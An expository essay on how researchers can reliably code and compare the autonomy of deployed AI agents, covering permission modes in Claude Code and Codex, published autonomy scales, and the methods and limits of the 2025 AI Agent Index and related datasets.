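# Building reliable datasets of how much autonomy deployed AI agents have across products

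## What does it mean to code an AI agent's autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions, such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Agents differ in how much they do before a person has to step in. Coding this autonomy means reading evidence about a product and assigning it to fixed categories under written rules. "Coding" here is a social science term, unrelated to programming. Many companies now sell agents, but no agreed dataset compares them.

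Claude Code, a programming agent that Anthropic sells, shows why a dataset of agent autonomy is hard to build. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* describes several modes that a user can choose. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. In bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code skips prompts and safety checks for all but a few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory. If two researchers had to record whether Claude Code acts without approval, one could write "no" after running it in Manual mode and the other "yes" after running it in bypassPermissions mode, and both would be accurately reporting what they saw.

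The sensible unit to describe is a configuration, meaning a product in one particular setting (version, mode, permissions, tools) on a given date. Agreeing to count only the default does not help much, because the default itself varies. In February 2026, Claude Code's default settings required users to approve each action, as Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) noted. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on three of its subscription plans would start in auto mode from the 14th. By late November, auto mode was the starting mode on every plan, but only from version 2.1.283 and only for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In the newest versions, a run that a script launches starts in Manual mode unless someone sets another mode, and the program refuses any action that needs approval because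 nobody is there to give it. So the entry "asks first by default" is right or wrong depending on the month, the version, the plan and how the user started the program.

### What surrounds the model

A language model by itself only produces text. A program around it, which developers call a harness or scaffold, makes it an agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. The program checks that request against its permissions and carries it out, blocks it, or shows it to a person for approval. It passes the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or somebody stops it.

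Much of an agent's autonomy depends on the checking step. When a user asks Claude Code to fix a failing test and publish the result, Manual mode normally prompts the user for each of the edit, the test run and the upload. In auto mode, with the same model and tools, an edit inside the project folder goes through without a prompt, the test command goes to the reviewing model, and a force push, which overwrites shared history, is blocked unless the user has specifically asked for it.

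Permissions and approval prompts are separate controls, and vendors combine them differently. *Sandbox*, a page in OpenAI's documentation for its programming agent Codex, distinguishes the boundary that limits what the agent can reach from the policy that determines when it must stop for approval. As OpenAI described it in mid-2026, Codex by default edited files and ran routine commands inside the user's workspace without confirmation, and stopped when a task required going outside that workspace. A researcher who counted prompts would rank this configuration as more autonomous than Claude Code in Manual mode, but a researcher who looked at how much of the machine the agent could touch might not rank it higher.

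Some agents do not need a person to start them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, describes business products that start work when an event occurs, such as an email arriving or a database changing, and then carry out the task with no human involvement.

Several parties can shape how much autonomy an agent has. Breeze, an agent builder from the software company HubSpot, runs on models that OpenAI develops. HubSpot supplies the program around the models and a set of templates. The business that buys Breeze decides whether each agent it sets up needs approval to act. Approval is the default, but Staufer and colleagues found that agents with automatic triggers can work in the background without it. An employee whose records the agent updates may not have made any of these choices.

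Anthropic both develops the model behind Claude Code and sells the product, but customers still have considerable influence over how autonomously it works. Anthropic trains the model to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, so some pauses come from the model rather than from a setting. Employers can turn auto mode off for their staff or make it the default, as the health company Garner Health did for all 550 of its staff. Users can also write their own rules. By Anthropic's count, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that approves shell commands in advance, and nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. Claude Code may rarely ask these users for approval, even in Manual mode.

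### Coders and codebooks

A coder is whoever assigns the categories, usually a trained person but recently sometimes a language model. The codebook is the set of written rules, covering the questions, the permitted answers, the evidence that counts, and what to do in hard cases. A first draft of one entry might contain the question "In this configuration, can the agent run a command that changes files without approval?" and the answers "yes", "no" and "not stated".

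For Claude Code in Manual mode, with no extra rules, the answer is "no". Auto mode is harder to code because another model reviews the command before it runs. A coder who counts any check as approval will answer "no", and one who counts only a human decision will answer "yes", even though both understood the same page equally well. The same problem arises with OpenAI's Codex, which sends approval requests to the user by default but has a setting that sends eligible ones to a reviewer agent. The codebook has to define approval, for instance by stating that only a person's decision counts. That definition is partly a convention, but once it is written down, two coders can apply it to both products and reach the same answer.

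Autonomy can be coded in levels as well as yes or no. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, L1 to L5, based on the user's role, from operator to observer. The first version of a codebook seldom fits real cases, so coders usually test and revise it. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations between people and an AI agent that helps them reflect, two coders labelled the same 40 turns, compared their answers, and revised the codebook where they had disagreed. They then worked independently on a fresh sample of 100 turns by the agent and 100 by participants. The fresh sample matters because coders who have just discussed 40 turns will naturally agree about those 40.

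### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which independent coders give the same code to the same case. Validity is the degree to which a code measures what the researchers set out to measure. (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses "reliability" in a different sense, for how dependably an agent itself performs.)

Autonomy seems difficult to code reliably. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed AI systems that carry out scientific research and had a second coder label ten of them without seeing the first coder's answers. The two coders agreed in 90% of cases about what the developers had released, such as program code and prompts, but in only 50% about the system's level of autonomy. The second coder had read only the abstracts of papers that the first had read in full, which explains some of the disagreement. But that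 was true for both questions, and agreement was still much higher on what had been released. Ten systems are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

A code can also be perfectly reliable without measuring autonomy well. Suppose a codebook scores autonomy as the number of minutes an agent works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Any two coders with the same log will write down the same number. Anthropic used this measure for Claude Code and found that the longest stretches of work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, but it called the measure "an imperfect proxy for autonomy". The score falls when a faster model does the same job in less time, or when an agent finishes sooner by dividing the job among several helpers, even though the user is supervising no more closely than before.

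### The comparison with conflict data

Researchers who study armed conflict have dealt with these problems for decades. Their coders read news and other reports and extract event data, which are records of who did what to whom, when and where. Two of the best-known collections come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden and from ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data). For example, a coder might read a newspaper report of a clash near a village and record the date, the place, the two sides and the number of dead. The totals depend on the rules in each codebook. Uppsala's event dataset includes only incidents in which at least one person died, while ACLED also records protests and clashes without deaths. Researchers have also measured errors in such records by giving the same reports to several coders, comparing datasets, and checking press-based records against military logs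 and other lists. They found wrong locations, conflicting death counts and missing events, and the press had missed more events in some places than in others.

Anyone who codes agents from public documents faces a similar problem, because the documents are incomplete. Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries in their index. Missing information is also hard to interpret. In *Delegation and Oversight*, Caro-Burnett (2026) had a language model score 35 AI configurations on features such as planning and background work, with a zero wherever the documents gave no evidence of the feature. A zero may therefore mean that the product lacks the feature or that nobody described it, much as an empty month in a conflict dataset may mean peace or a shortage of reporters.

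The sources also have interests in what they report, since armies have reasons to understate their losses and vendors have products to sell. Anthropic supported its new default with an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while auto mode caught 89%. Those figures may well be right, but Anthropic also wanted customers to accept fewer prompts. In both fields, a person also has to decide whether an ambiguous case fits a category.

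Unlike conflict researchers, who record events, coders of agent autonomy record product settings. A setting often lasts for months, so a coder who doubts the documentation can frequently install that version, choose the mode and see whether a prompt appears. Conflict researchers can rarely make a check like that, because a battle happens only once. A setting also needs a start and an end date, rather than the single date recorded for an event. Gaps are easier to see in autonomy data because a product on public sale can at least be listed by name with blank fields, whereas a clash that nobody reported is missing from the dataset entirely.

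Inspecting a product has limits. Anthropic can turn auto mode off from its own servers, so two people with the same version may see different behaviour. Outsiders usually cannot enter a company's private deployment, and they cannot watch how customers use a product. For example, Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, and outside coders cannot check that figure by installing the software. Coders who study actual use rather than settings therefore face nearly all of the conflict researcher's difficulties.

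### Who would use the data

Governments have begun to ask for things that such a dataset would describe. In January 2026 Singapore published guidance asking organisations that deploy agents to limit the agents' autonomy and define checkpoints that require human approval, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from MDDI, the country's digital ministry. In the same month the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation requested methods for measuring and improving the secure deployment of agents, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). The center has since started a standards programme, introduced in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. Comparable records across products would show officials how many already offer human checkpoints and how many have them on by default.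 They would also make it easier to apply the recommendation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that agents with more autonomy should meet higher standards of reliability.

Researchers who follow trends instead want to know whether products are moving away from human approval of each action. Anthropic moved from such approval to automated review in 2026, and by then Codex was already running routine commands without asking, but two vendors are too few to establish a trend. Dated records for several dozen products could show whether there is one, which Anthropic's usage study could not do because it covered only the company's own customers.

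Buyers need the detail most. A hospital that requires a person to sign off every insurance claim an agent handles would need to know more than that the agent "starts in Manual mode". Under Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in Manual mode unless someone has chosen otherwise, but auto and bypass modes remain available. The hospital would also need to know that an administrator can block those modes. Caro-Burnett's economic model describes this sort of purchase, in which the vendor sells products with different limits on autonomy and the user later decides how much of the permitted autonomy to use.

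## Which kind of autonomy should be recorded?

Vendors, buyers and researchers use "autonomy" for at least four quantities. Capability is what an agent could accomplish if nobody restricted it. Permitted autonomy is the most that a configuration allows the agent to do without a person's involvement. Default autonomy is what the product allows before the user changes any settings. Exercised autonomy is how much the agent does in real use without a person's involvement.

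All four can differ for one developer using Claude Code in a terminal. Suppose the model can fix a failing test and publish the fix without help. That capability is the same in every mode. Recent versions default to auto mode, in which a second model reviews the riskier steps. Switching to bypassPermissions raises permitted autonomy to almost everything the machine allows. But if a cautious developer tells the agent to stop after every file and reads each change before letting it continue, exercised autonomy is low even in that mode.

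It makes sense to build a dataset that covers many vendors around permitted and default autonomy, because outside coders can check both themselves. They would need test results to measure capability and usage records to measure exercised autonomy, so the dataset can give each of these a separate column for any published figures.

Some companies already grade capability and permission separately. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe how the oil company ExxonMobil gives an agent one grade for capability (C1 to C5) and another for allowed autonomy (A1 to A5). One of its agents finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. The agent is graded C4 because it divides the job into detection, diagnosis and repair and passes each part to a specialised sub-agent. The company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential steps, because a badly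 chosen repair job could corrupt other data downstream. If the company ran the agent at A2 instead, where it would only recommend repairs, its capability grade would still be C4.

Zheng and colleagues treat capability as a ceiling, so a C3 agent can receive at most an A3. That rule is sensible for a company deciding how far to trust an agent, but it does not describe what products allow. A business can let a poor model send emails unsupervised, and a dataset should be able to record that combination, which is probably among those regulators would most like to find. The A grades also record a management decision that the software may not enforce, so a coder who reads the policy still has to check the settings.

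### Time horizons and task difficulty

The best-known capability measure for agents is the "time horizon", and people often read it as the length of time an agent can act alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page from the nonprofit that developed the measure, explains that it describes the difficulty of tasks. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks uses their average successful time as the measure of difficulty. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve of this form:

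p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, p is the chance that the agent succeeds, and METR estimates a and b separately for each agent. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half, so log t = a/b. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

Those two hours are how long the work would take a person, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The horizon also doesn't measure how much an agent is allowed to do without permission. During the test, the agent works with its tools until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or text, so the horizon is the same whether a customer approves every command or lets the agent run without approval.

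METR warned on its page in May 2026 that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Faisal, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relays a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A customer could still let an agent do that kind of work without any approval prompts.

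Even as a measure of capability, the time horizon should be interpreted carefully. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A dataset could list the horizon as background on the model, but the horizon doesn't measure how much a product lets that model do.

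### The five levels of Feng, McDonald and Zhang

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". Autonomy is therefore a design decision, which a developer can change without changing the model or tools. The paper distinguishes autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs calculations all day with nobody watching. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

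The scale has five levels, each with controls that an agent at that level must offer. The products in the last column are the paper's examples, as they stood in June 2025.

| Level | User's role | Required controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | User manages the plan; agent acts only when invoked or approved | Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT Canvas |
| L2 | Collaborator | Control can pass both ways; both sides see progress | OpenAI Operator |
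| L3 | Consultant | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond simple approval | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent |
| L4 | Approver | Approval of consequential actions; user can set the conditions | Manus, Devin |
| L5 | Observer | Emergency off-switch | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

In a running example, only the agent's autonomy varies. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer it shares with the user, who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

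At L1, the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises reports on request and offers code completions when the user starts working with the data.

At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The agent reads reports, while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent hits a paywall, it notifies the user, who decides whether to skip the article. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.

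At L3, the agent plans and does most of the work itself. The user can no longer rewrite the plan but can ask the agent to revise it. The agent asks the user which literature to explore further, and the user can pause it and ask it to redo a step.

At L4, the user states in advance which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent shows its plan only to inform the user. It returns to the user when it needs a password or an access key, and once more to confirm the format of the report.

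At L5, the agent delivers a finished report with code and figures. The user can read the activity log but can affect the work only by shutting everything down.

### Using the levels to code products

The levels are easy to tell apart in the example because several features change together from one level to the next. Real products combine features from different levels. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the user approves most actions, which fits L1. The user can also edit any file the agent has written, as at L2, and the model asks questions about ambiguous requests, as at L3. Users can also write rules about which commands need approval, which is an L4 control. Careful annotators could therefore choose any of these four levels and find support in the paper.

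Some boundaries are also hard to observe. To tell L2 from L1, a coder can see within minutes whether the agent keeps working while the user does something else. To tell L3 from L2, the coder has to establish whether the user can take over directly or can only send requests. A take-over button is visible, but the paper states only that an L3 agent "may" lack one, so seeing one doesn't rule out L3. The test works badly for programming agents because anyone with access can edit the files these agents produce.

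L3 and L4 agents both stop to ask the user questions, but they ask different kinds. An L3 agent might ask what the user wants from a report, while an L4 agent might propose a bulleted document and wait for approval. To record this difference, someone has to run the agent on several tasks and classify its questions. The result may change with the task or when the vendor updates the model, even if every setting stays the same.

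The step from L4 to L5 combines two changes. The agent no longer needs the user, and the user can no longer intervene except by switching it off. In bypassPermissions mode, Claude Code asks for almost no approvals, but a user at the keyboard can still interrupt it, so on a strict reading it is not at L5. When a script starts Claude Code in Manual mode, the user has no part in the run, but the agent has less freedom than in an ordinary auto mode session because the program blocks any action that needs approval. A dataset would describe both cases better if it recorded which actions need a person's approval and whether a person can redirect the agent while it works, instead of a single level.

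*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines the user as whoever makes the initial request, "human or AI", which creates a further problem. In its example, a chatbot passes a patient's question to a specialised medical agent, so the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent checks every step with the chatbot, it belongs at L1, even though no person has seen those steps. This classification is useful to a developer assembling a system from several agents, but misleading to a buyer who wants to know whether a human is in control. A dataset about human involvement should count only people as users and should code the system as a whole, as Zheng and colleagues do when they grade capability.

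The paper proposes a test called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it is rated L5. Otherwise the tester adds the sort of help an L4 user would give, then an L3 user, and so on until the agent passes. Unfortunately, this makes the rating depend on capability again. An agent that never asks for approval would score L5 on easy tasks and perhaps L3 on hard ones, with identical settings. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is worth knowing but differs from how much supervision the product imposes.

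### Older scales and their descendants

Graded scales of automation long predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Parasuraman and colleagues later distinguished types of automation as well as levels, so a system could be highly automated in gathering information but leave the decision to a person.

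The most influential descendant is J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) driving scale, which *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises and adapts to AI agents. At level 2 the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take control. At level 4 the same conditions apply, but no driver needs to intervene. Level 5 removes the conditions. A single scale hides the fact that the steps up to level 4 change what the driver has to do, while the step to level 5 changes where the car can go. Zheng and colleagues make a related objection, that such scales often merge what a system is able to do with what it is permitted to do.

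Researchers continue to copy the format. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) sorts agents that work with databases into levels L0 to L5 on the model of J3016. Despite the similar labels, these levels are not interchangeable with those in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses another six-level scale, by Mirsky, and assigns L2 to agents that sent emails, ran shell commands and managed files on their own. They fell short of L3 because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them and hand it back to a person. An agent moves up Mirsky's scale by learning when to involve a human, whereas an agent that involves its user more often moves down the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. A dataset that imports levels from published papers has to record which scale each one came from, and it cannot convert between them by matching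 the numbers.

### Dividing autonomy into attributes

Another approach is to describe an agent with several scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four: autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. They score efficacy by combining the agent's causal impact with the type of environment, so an agent with limited powers in the physical world gets the same E.3 as one with intermediate powers that acts through human intermediaries. They then draw up profiles of four systems:

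| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

AlphaGo, which can only play the board game Go, has the same autonomy score as a general-purpose model that operates a computer. Anybody who saw only that score would miss nearly everything that makes the general-purpose model riskier.

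The autonomy scores, however, partly measure the breadth of an agent's abilities, which already has its own dimension, generality. An agent at A.1 can carry out a single automated task, one at A.2 a range of tasks and one at A.3 the majority, so the score rises with breadth as well as with freedom from oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also define autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) calls it a capacity to operate without external guidance. Both definitions emphasize capability. The column for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be the same whether a customer approved every click or none.

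For coding products, a narrower division is more useful. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) keeps the five levels of user involvement and adds a separate five-level scale for agency, meaning the agent's operational reach. The paper assigns reversibility to agency because whether somebody can undo an action depends on the action and the tool, not on who approved it. ExxonMobil's A3 grade combines approval and reversibility. An agent qualifies if a person approves its actions, the actions are reversible, or some other safeguard is in place, so two agents at A3 may have no safeguard in common. Separate columns for approval and reversibility would show the difference. Cihon and colleagues have also proposed scoring separate attributes, by inspecting an agent's code.

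### Ranks, averages and indexes

The levels from L1 to L5 form an ordinal scale, meaning they have an order but no defined distances between them. A researcher can say that an L4 product has more autonomy than an L2 product, but not whether the gap between L4 and L5 is as large as the gap between L1 and L2.

Averaging autonomy levels requires assuming how far apart they are. Suppose vendor A sells one product at L1 and one at L5, and vendor B sells two at L3. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, both vendors average 3. If L5 counts as 9 instead, because losing the means to intervene is a big step, vendor A averages 5 and vendor B still averages 3. If L3 counts as 4, L4 as 4.5 and L5 as 5, vendor A averages 3 and vendor B averages 4. All three numberings keep the levels in the same order, so the comparison of averages depends on an arbitrary choice. The share of products at L4 or above avoids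 this problem, since it is half for vendor A and zero for vendor B under any numbering.

An additive index, which sums or averages scores on several attributes, also assumes that a low score on one attribute can offset a high score on another. Suppose freedom from approval and access to tools are each scored from 1 to 3 and then added. An agent that needs approval for everything but can reach every system in the company gets 1 + 3 = 4, the same total as an agent that needs no approval but has only a calculator (3 + 1). Few buyers would regard them as equivalent. Whether scores can offset each other in this way is a question for any index built from feature scores, including Caro-Burnett's.

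Liu and colleagues designed ARC to sort agents into low, medium and high risk. It scores twelve dimensions from 1 to 3, including autonomy, reversibility and data sensitivity, and averages them. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 averages about 1.17, well under the 1.5 that marks medium risk. To keep the average from hiding that 3, ARC puts any agent with a 3 in the high tier and any agent with a 2 in at least the medium tier. These rules make the average irrelevant. An agent with all 1s averages 1, and an agent can reach 1.5 only if it has a 2 or a 3, which already determines its tier. In effect, ARC classifies agents by their worst score. That is defensible for risk, where one serious weakness may be enough to cause harm, but it would be a crude measure of autonomy. An agent with one high score would rank the same as an agent with twelve.

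### One level or several attributes

A single level has several advantages. Lawyers and risk officers can use it without learning how an agent works, and Zheng and colleagues warn that staff will apply a complicated framework inconsistently or ignore it. A level defined by the user's role should also remain usable longer as technology changes than one tied to particular tools. Rules also need thresholds, which a single level can provide. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes certificates in which an independent body would state the maximum level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A certificate with fifteen entries would be harder for a purchasing department to use, and each extra entry gives coders another chance to make a mistake.

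One argument for recording several attributes is that a single configuration often treats different actions differently. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, treats a file edit, a test command and a force push in three different ways, so no single level describes all three. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) presents an agent design with a separate degree of autonomy for each skill. The agent gains autonomy on a skill only with evidence of competence and a person's recorded authorisation, and loses it automatically if quality drops.

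Recording attributes is better than recording a level, mainly because a researcher who knows which actions need approval and whether a person can intervene can work out a level later, but can't recover those details from "L4" alone. Working out the level requires a published rule. If the rule scores an agent by its freest action, Claude Code in auto mode scores high because it can edit without approval; if it uses the most consequential action, the same configuration scores lower because the force push is blocked. Readers who disagree with the rule can apply another one to the same records.

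## How have researchers coded agents from public documents?

Two datasets rate the autonomy of agents on the market using public documents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, gives each product a level, or more often a range of levels, on the scale from L1 to L5. Caro-Burnett scores each product on eight features and averages the scores. Nine products appear in both. Both datasets rate chat assistants as less autonomous than agents built to carry out tasks, but they rank the task agents in opposite orders.

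### Building the 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues asked three chatbots in research mode for significant agents, which gave them 95 candidates. They compared this list with existing directories and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. To be included, a product had to reach at least L2, have write access to a computer and be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, among other signs of agency. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be open to the public, usable without engineering skills and suited to general tasks. GitHub Copilot failed the general-task requirement because it only helps with code, while Claude Code met it because people can use it for other work.

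Thirty products remained: 12 chat applications with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms that businesses use to build their own agents. Each product has 45 fields, for a total of 1,350 entries. Five fields deal with autonomy and control. One records the agent's level of autonomy, with an explanation. Another records which actions need approval, whether one approval also covers later actions, and whether the user can withdraw approval. The other three cover how users can watch the agent, stop it and track its use. Answers are free text and average 14 words.

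Seven of the researchers did the coding, and each took categories of fields rather than products, so the same person decided what counted as "approval" for a chatbot and for an enterprise platform. But one person's reading of a field can become its definition without anybody noticing. Yawen Duan led the work on the Chinese agents, so some of the differences between Chinese and other products could be differences between coders.

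The coders read documentation, websites, papers and governance documents. They opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but ran no experiments. For enterprise platforms, they described the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, so these entries come close to describing permitted autonomy. A second annotator reviewed every entry, and the team screened the entries with a language model, GPT-5.2.

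In December 2025 the team sent each company its draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. About 23% of the companies replied in some form, but they gave substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products. A lack of reply doesn't confirm an entry, since the company may have found nothing wrong or may never have opened the draft. The correspondence is confidential, so readers can't see what changes the companies requested.

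Of the 227 entries without information, 135 are among the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, which have little to do with autonomy. Of the other 1,110 entries, 92 (about 8%) lack information, so the coders' main difficulty with autonomy was probably interpreting the documents they had.

### Autonomy by type of product

Staufer and colleagues place the chat assistants Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT at L1 to L3, because each carries out one set of actions and then waits for the next prompt. They place browser agents such as Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet at L4 to L5, because users have little chance to steer them during a task. On enterprise platforms, the AI assistant that helps a business design an agent works at L1 to L2, while the finished agent often runs at L3 to L5 because it can start with nobody present.

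The Index also reports that three command-line agents ask for confirmation before sensitive operations such as file edits and commands, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments. Twenty of the 30 products document a way to pause or stop the agent. Four others, including HubSpot's Breeze and IBM's watsonx, run autonomously with no documented way to stop them. These findings are easier to check than an autonomy level because a coder can look for a specific control, such as a stop button.

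Many products are coded with a range of autonomy levels because they can work in more than one way. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry gives L1 to L4. In plan mode, the agent behaves much like a chatbot, and with automatic approval on, it takes several steps without asking. The Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry gives L2 to L4 and ties each level to behavior a reader can verify. The user can take over and hand back control (L2), the agent can ask for feedback (L3), and it sometimes goes ahead if no feedback comes (L4).

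A range is more accurate than a single level for such products, but a range of L1 to L4 rules out only L5. A range also doesn't show which level a new user gets or which setting produces which level.

The coders also seem to have used different grounds for different products. Claude Code's range depends on its modes, while Codex's range of L1 to L3 depends partly on how people use it. The AI Agent Index's *Codex* entry describes users' tasks as "often narrow in scope" and says complex ones need several rounds of conversation. According to the same entry, Codex edits files in a trusted folder without asking and interrupts only when it needs to go further, so a coder who looked only at settings could reasonably have given it L4. The remarks on narrow tasks also appear, nearly word for word, in the Index's *ChatGPT* and *Gemini* entries, both rated L1 to L2.

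Ranges also make it hard to count products. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that 13 agents have "frontier levels of autonomy" and that only four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. The page doesn't explain which levels count as frontier. One of the four is Codex, whose range stops at L3, which is also the paper's upper limit for ordinary chat assistants.

Some autonomy levels differ between the paper and the AI Agent Index's online entries. The paper lists Microsoft Copilot Studio among platforms whose agents often run at L3 to L5, while the *Copilot Agents* entry gives L2 to L4. The paper's range for browser agents is L4 to L5, while the *Browser Use* entry gives only L5. Small differences are understandable because the paper summarises groups, but anyone reusing the data should take levels from the individual entries.

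### The broader 2024 edition

The first edition of the AI Agent Index covered 67 systems. Its team looked for systems between August 2024 and January 2025 and sorted them into software, computer use, research, robotics, "universal" and "other", according to the edition's *Further Details* page. The edition included specialised agents. Staufer and colleagues report that it also included a number of agents built by academic groups, which answered the team's questions more often than companies did.

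The 2024 team put all releases and configurations of a system into one entry, so an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet shared a row with the same agent running on GPT-4o. That is reasonable for a directory, but it hides any difference in autonomy between versions.

The two editions can't show whether agents became more autonomous in 2025. The L1 to L5 scale came out after the first edition, and only nine fields carried over unchanged to the second. The second edition also dropped specialised products and concentrated on prominent, highly agentic ones, so the average entry would probably have looked more autonomous in 2025 even if no product on the market had changed.

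### Why 37 discrepancies in 1,350 is not a reliability estimate

Staufer and colleagues report discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries, which they resolved by discussion. The second annotator reviewed an existing answer instead of coding the product independently, so the 97% of entries without discrepancies doesn't measure agreement between independent coders.

Review is good at catching factual errors, such as a wrong release date, but poor at revealing when two careful people would interpret a category differently. For example, if the first coder writes "L1 to L4" for a product and gives a sensible reason, a reviewer who would have written "L2 to L4" on their own may approve it as close enough.

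The total also combines easy and hard fields. Two people will almost always agree about a product's name, website or developer. The level of autonomy is one field in 45, so it accounts for 30 of the 1,350 entries. If 15 of the 37 discrepancies were in that field, the coders would have disagreed about half of the autonomy levels, and the overall disagreement rate would still be under 3%. A breakdown by field would show whether this happened.

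Coders working independently can agree much less about autonomy, as in Ding and colleagues' small test, where agreement was 50%. The Index's levels may well be more reliable, but we can't tell from the 37 discrepancies.

### What the L2 requirement leaves out

The Index can't show how autonomy is distributed across all products, because it only includes products that reach at least L2. Suppose a market had 100 products, with 60 no higher than L1, 20 at L2 or L3, and 20 at L4 or L5. An index of every product at L2 or above would have 40 entries, and half of them would be at L4 or L5, compared with one fifth of the whole market.

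Low-autonomy products were less likely to be selected even before anyone applied this rule, because several of the prompts used to find candidates asked for systems that are "actually agentic, not just AI chatbots". The requirement for a well-known product or a large developer then removed small companies, whose agents may be either more or less autonomous.

The threshold is also hard to interpret. Staufer and colleagues borrow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of a system that does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. They treat this as equivalent to L2, at which the user and agent plan and carry out the work together, but the description sounds more like L4. The threshold must also apply to the highest level in a product's range, since ChatGPT qualifies with a range of L1 to L2.

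The Index still serves its main purpose, which was to document influential agents in depth. A reader can learn from it how Comet handles approval, for example. But to estimate what share of agents on sale ask for approval, researchers would need to list products without regard to their autonomy, then code all of them or a random sample.

### Caro-Burnett's feature scores

Caro-Burnett collected data to illustrate an economic model of why vendors tend to combine high autonomy with rich interfaces. The dataset has 35 configurations, based on documents collected on 7 and 8 May 2026. Caro-Burnett chose the configurations to show variety, so they don't represent the market either. About ten are kinds of deployment rather than named products, such as "procurement copilots". Other researchers can't check the scores for these by installing a product, and they might choose different documents to describe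 the same kind of deployment.

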